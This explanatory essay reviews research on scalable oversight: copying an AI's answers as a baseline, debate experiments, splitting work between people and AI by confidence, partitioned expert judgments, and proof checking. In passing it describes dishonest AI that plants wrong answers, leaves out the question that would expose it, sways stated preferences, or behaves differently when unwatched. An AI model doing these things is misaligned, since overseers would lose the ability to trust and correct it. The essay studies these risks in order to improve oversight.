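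Suppose the developer then trains the AI to predict the copied judgments. All 1,000 are approvals, so training reinforces the 200 wrong answers as much as the 800 right ones, and the AI learns to state 100% confidence. The developer sees the AI's Brier score against the raters' judgments improve from 0.04 to a perfect 0, while its score against the truth worsens from 0.16 to 0.20.

Independent raters make more mistakes than raters who copy, but the developer can correct for them. If questions with known answers show that independent raters approve 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and they approve 62% of answers overall, then (62 − 30)/(70 − 30) = 80% of the answers are right. This calculation doesn't work for raters who copy, because they approve right and wrong answers at the same rate, which makes the denominator zero.

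This correction relies on the raters' approval rates being the same on the hard questions, another assumption nobody can check. Their mistakes may also follow a pattern. If the 60 wrong answers they approved were all confident and neatly laid out, training would teach the AI to be confident and neat. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier research in which human feedback made models more convincing without making them more accurate. Raters' feedback can contain new information only if they are asked to stop copying, but a rater with nothing of her own to contribute will then supply noise or a bias for the AI to learn.

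### Deference as the baseline

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A reviewer can copy the AI's answers with almost no effort, so a method has to do better than copying before anyone can say that it improves the answers.

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an unreliable AI did substantially better than either the people or the AI alone. But a team can do that without any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the AI is right 75% of the time both on those and on the others. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the AI's answers to the rest, the team gets 30% + 0.7 × 75% = 82.5% right, even though she hasn't caught any errors by examining the AI's reasoning. This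 gain disappears once the AI can also answer every question she can.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 2022 data in *Confirmation Bias* and suggest that something like this happened. On factual questions, people did best when they sent the AI no messages, and conversations that ended in a wrong answer averaged 5.6 messages from the person, against 4.5 for those that ended in a right one. This is only suggestive, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. The pattern didn't appear in a second task about long stories, where people had no time to read the story and so could rarely have known the answer themselves.

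The researchers then ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers in Britain. Each answered 48 questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participants:

1. Stated a probability for each answer.
2. Read an answer from GPT-4, knowing only that it was right most of the time.
3. Stated their probabilities again.
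4. Spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI.
5. Gave their final probabilities.

Half of them also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people check that particular answer. Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so about 16 hours of research per person produced no more right answers than copying GPT-4's would have. In a smaller experiment with an older model, people who chatted with the AI scored 69%, while the AI alone scored 75%.

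When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after their research. Many had found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as support. One wrote: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." But a fruitless search is strong evidence only if it was likely to expose an error. If a layperson finds nothing against 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, a fruitless search should raise the probability that an answer is right from 75% to only 77%. Experts who examined the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

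The research had some value, because people's confidence in GPT-4's answers rose less when the answers were wrong than when they were right. The model dates from 2023, the participants weren't experts, and Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about more elaborate methods. They recommend that anyone testing such a method compare it with what they call open consultancy, in which people see the answer the AI itself chose. Many earlier studies made the AI argue for a wrong answer half the time, so people who simply copied its answer would score 50%, which is easy to beat.

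In debate, one of the more elaborate methods, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known scientific and technical topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised it to 65.3%. Advice from a single AI arguing for an assigned answer didn't help. But five other models, answering the same kind of question without debate, were right about 85% to 93% of the time, so people would have been much more accurate copying any of them.

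Supporters of debate can fairly object that copying works only if the AI answers honestly, and that debate is supposed to protect people when it doesn't. The value of that protection depends on how likely dishonesty is. Suppose copying is right 90% of the time with an honest AI and 10% of the time with one that deliberately answers wrongly. A method that is right 80% of the time in both situations beats copying if the chance of dishonesty is above 12.5%. For a method that is right 57.6% of the time, the chance must be above about 40%. Both thresholds would be lower if a dishonest answer did more damage than an honest mistake. An oversight method therefore needs testing against both the AI's ordinary answers and planted wrong ones.

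Use of these oversight methods lags well behind the research on them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Beating deference by splitting the work

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did better than copying the AI's answers by sending people only the cases where the AI was uncertain, a method called selective automation. In their paper, *Human-AI Complementarity*, people and an AI with a search engine checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence, which was fairly well calibrated. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

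On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Letting the raters decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave separate groups different kinds of help from the same AI. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters scored as follows:

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
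|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with its reasoning or its confidence. Showing them only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A version of debate that presented one case for each verdict didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help either, perhaps because raters ignored so much of the text.

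With evidence to help the raters, the split system reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, practiced raters working alone scored 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they tested it, which probably inflates the result slightly.

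*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by one of the same researchers, found much less room for improvement. It used GPT-5-mini and a mixture of tasks, including science questions, long documents and spotting deception. Splitting the work raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 50%. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

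The participants were members of the public, and experts might have added more. Even so, splitting by confidence can fail on the tasks where oversight matters most. It also needs an answer key to set the cutoff. The DeepMind researchers could find the right one only by comparing the participants' and the AI's answers with those of high-quality human raters, and they expect such keys to become harder to get as AI improves.

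### What a weaker reviewer can still supply

A reviewer knows what she wants better than the AI does, even if she reasons less well. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The researchers asked a model which of two poems was better without telling it about the preference, and it did no better than guessing. Jain and colleagues add that human values keep changing, so people will have to keep answering questions about what they want.

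A skeptic can reply that people don't reliably report even what they want. One reader of *Human-AI Complementarity*, the DeepMind team's LessWrong post about its work, argued that people aren't consistent enough for this to work, even in neutral conditions. An AI can also influence what people say they want, as happened when experts adopted an agent's choice of method. Once the AI has seen enough examples of sun poems, it can predict the next choice itself.

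Members of the DeepMind team have since left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that started with an $11 million grant and aims to build better human and AI judges. A commenter on its announcement, *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*, asked how the nonprofit will score questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as cultural bias.

The reviewer may also have private evidence, such as what she heard at lunch or the state of a machine in the next room, but such evidence may become scarcer as companies connect their AI systems to more tools and records. She might not recognize which of her facts matter. If she relies on the AI to ask about the relevant ones, a dishonest AI can leave out the question that would expose it.

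A reviewer can sometimes supply a useful fact without knowing the answer. A heart specialist, for example, may be able to say only that a patient's illness isn't a heart problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgments. Suppose each question has five options, and experts are equally likely to rule out any of the four wrong ones. A wrong answer will then match the excluded option a quarter of the time, so if 5% of the AI's answers match, about 20% must be wrong.

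This extends the audit to questions that no single person can answer, but it is very sensitive to the experts' mistakes. If they exclude the correct answer in 2% of cases, an AI that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right only 87.5% of the time.

Checks that don't depend on the AI's word are probably the most promising contribution. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof. Anthropic has published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days. A reviewer who couldn't follow a page of it can still rely on the result, even if she doesn't trust Claude. She must still check that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. That is fairly easy for a theorem this famous, but nobody knows how to write "this change contains nothing an attacker could use" as a formal statement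 that covers everything people mean by it.

Weaker checks can also be combined into a stronger one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person accepts an AI's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is one half and the checks are independent, a false claim passes ten of them about once in 1,000 attempts. The procedure also allows for human error. If the person makes mistakes on 5% of the checks, and the claim passes whenever she does, a false claim passes all ten about once in 630 attempts. But if one misleading document could fool her on every check, doing ten gives her no more protection than doing one.

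Experiments are the natural check when a claim can't be settled by proof. The company could hire people to attack a copy of its system, or test whether an AI behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that somebody must still judge how relevant an experiment is to the original question, and that misjudging this can invalidate the whole conclusion. Ten failed attacks are weak evidence of safety if real attackers would try something else. Breaking the question into smaller ones helps only if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. The paper says nobody yet knows how far that is true for the hardest questions about AI safety.
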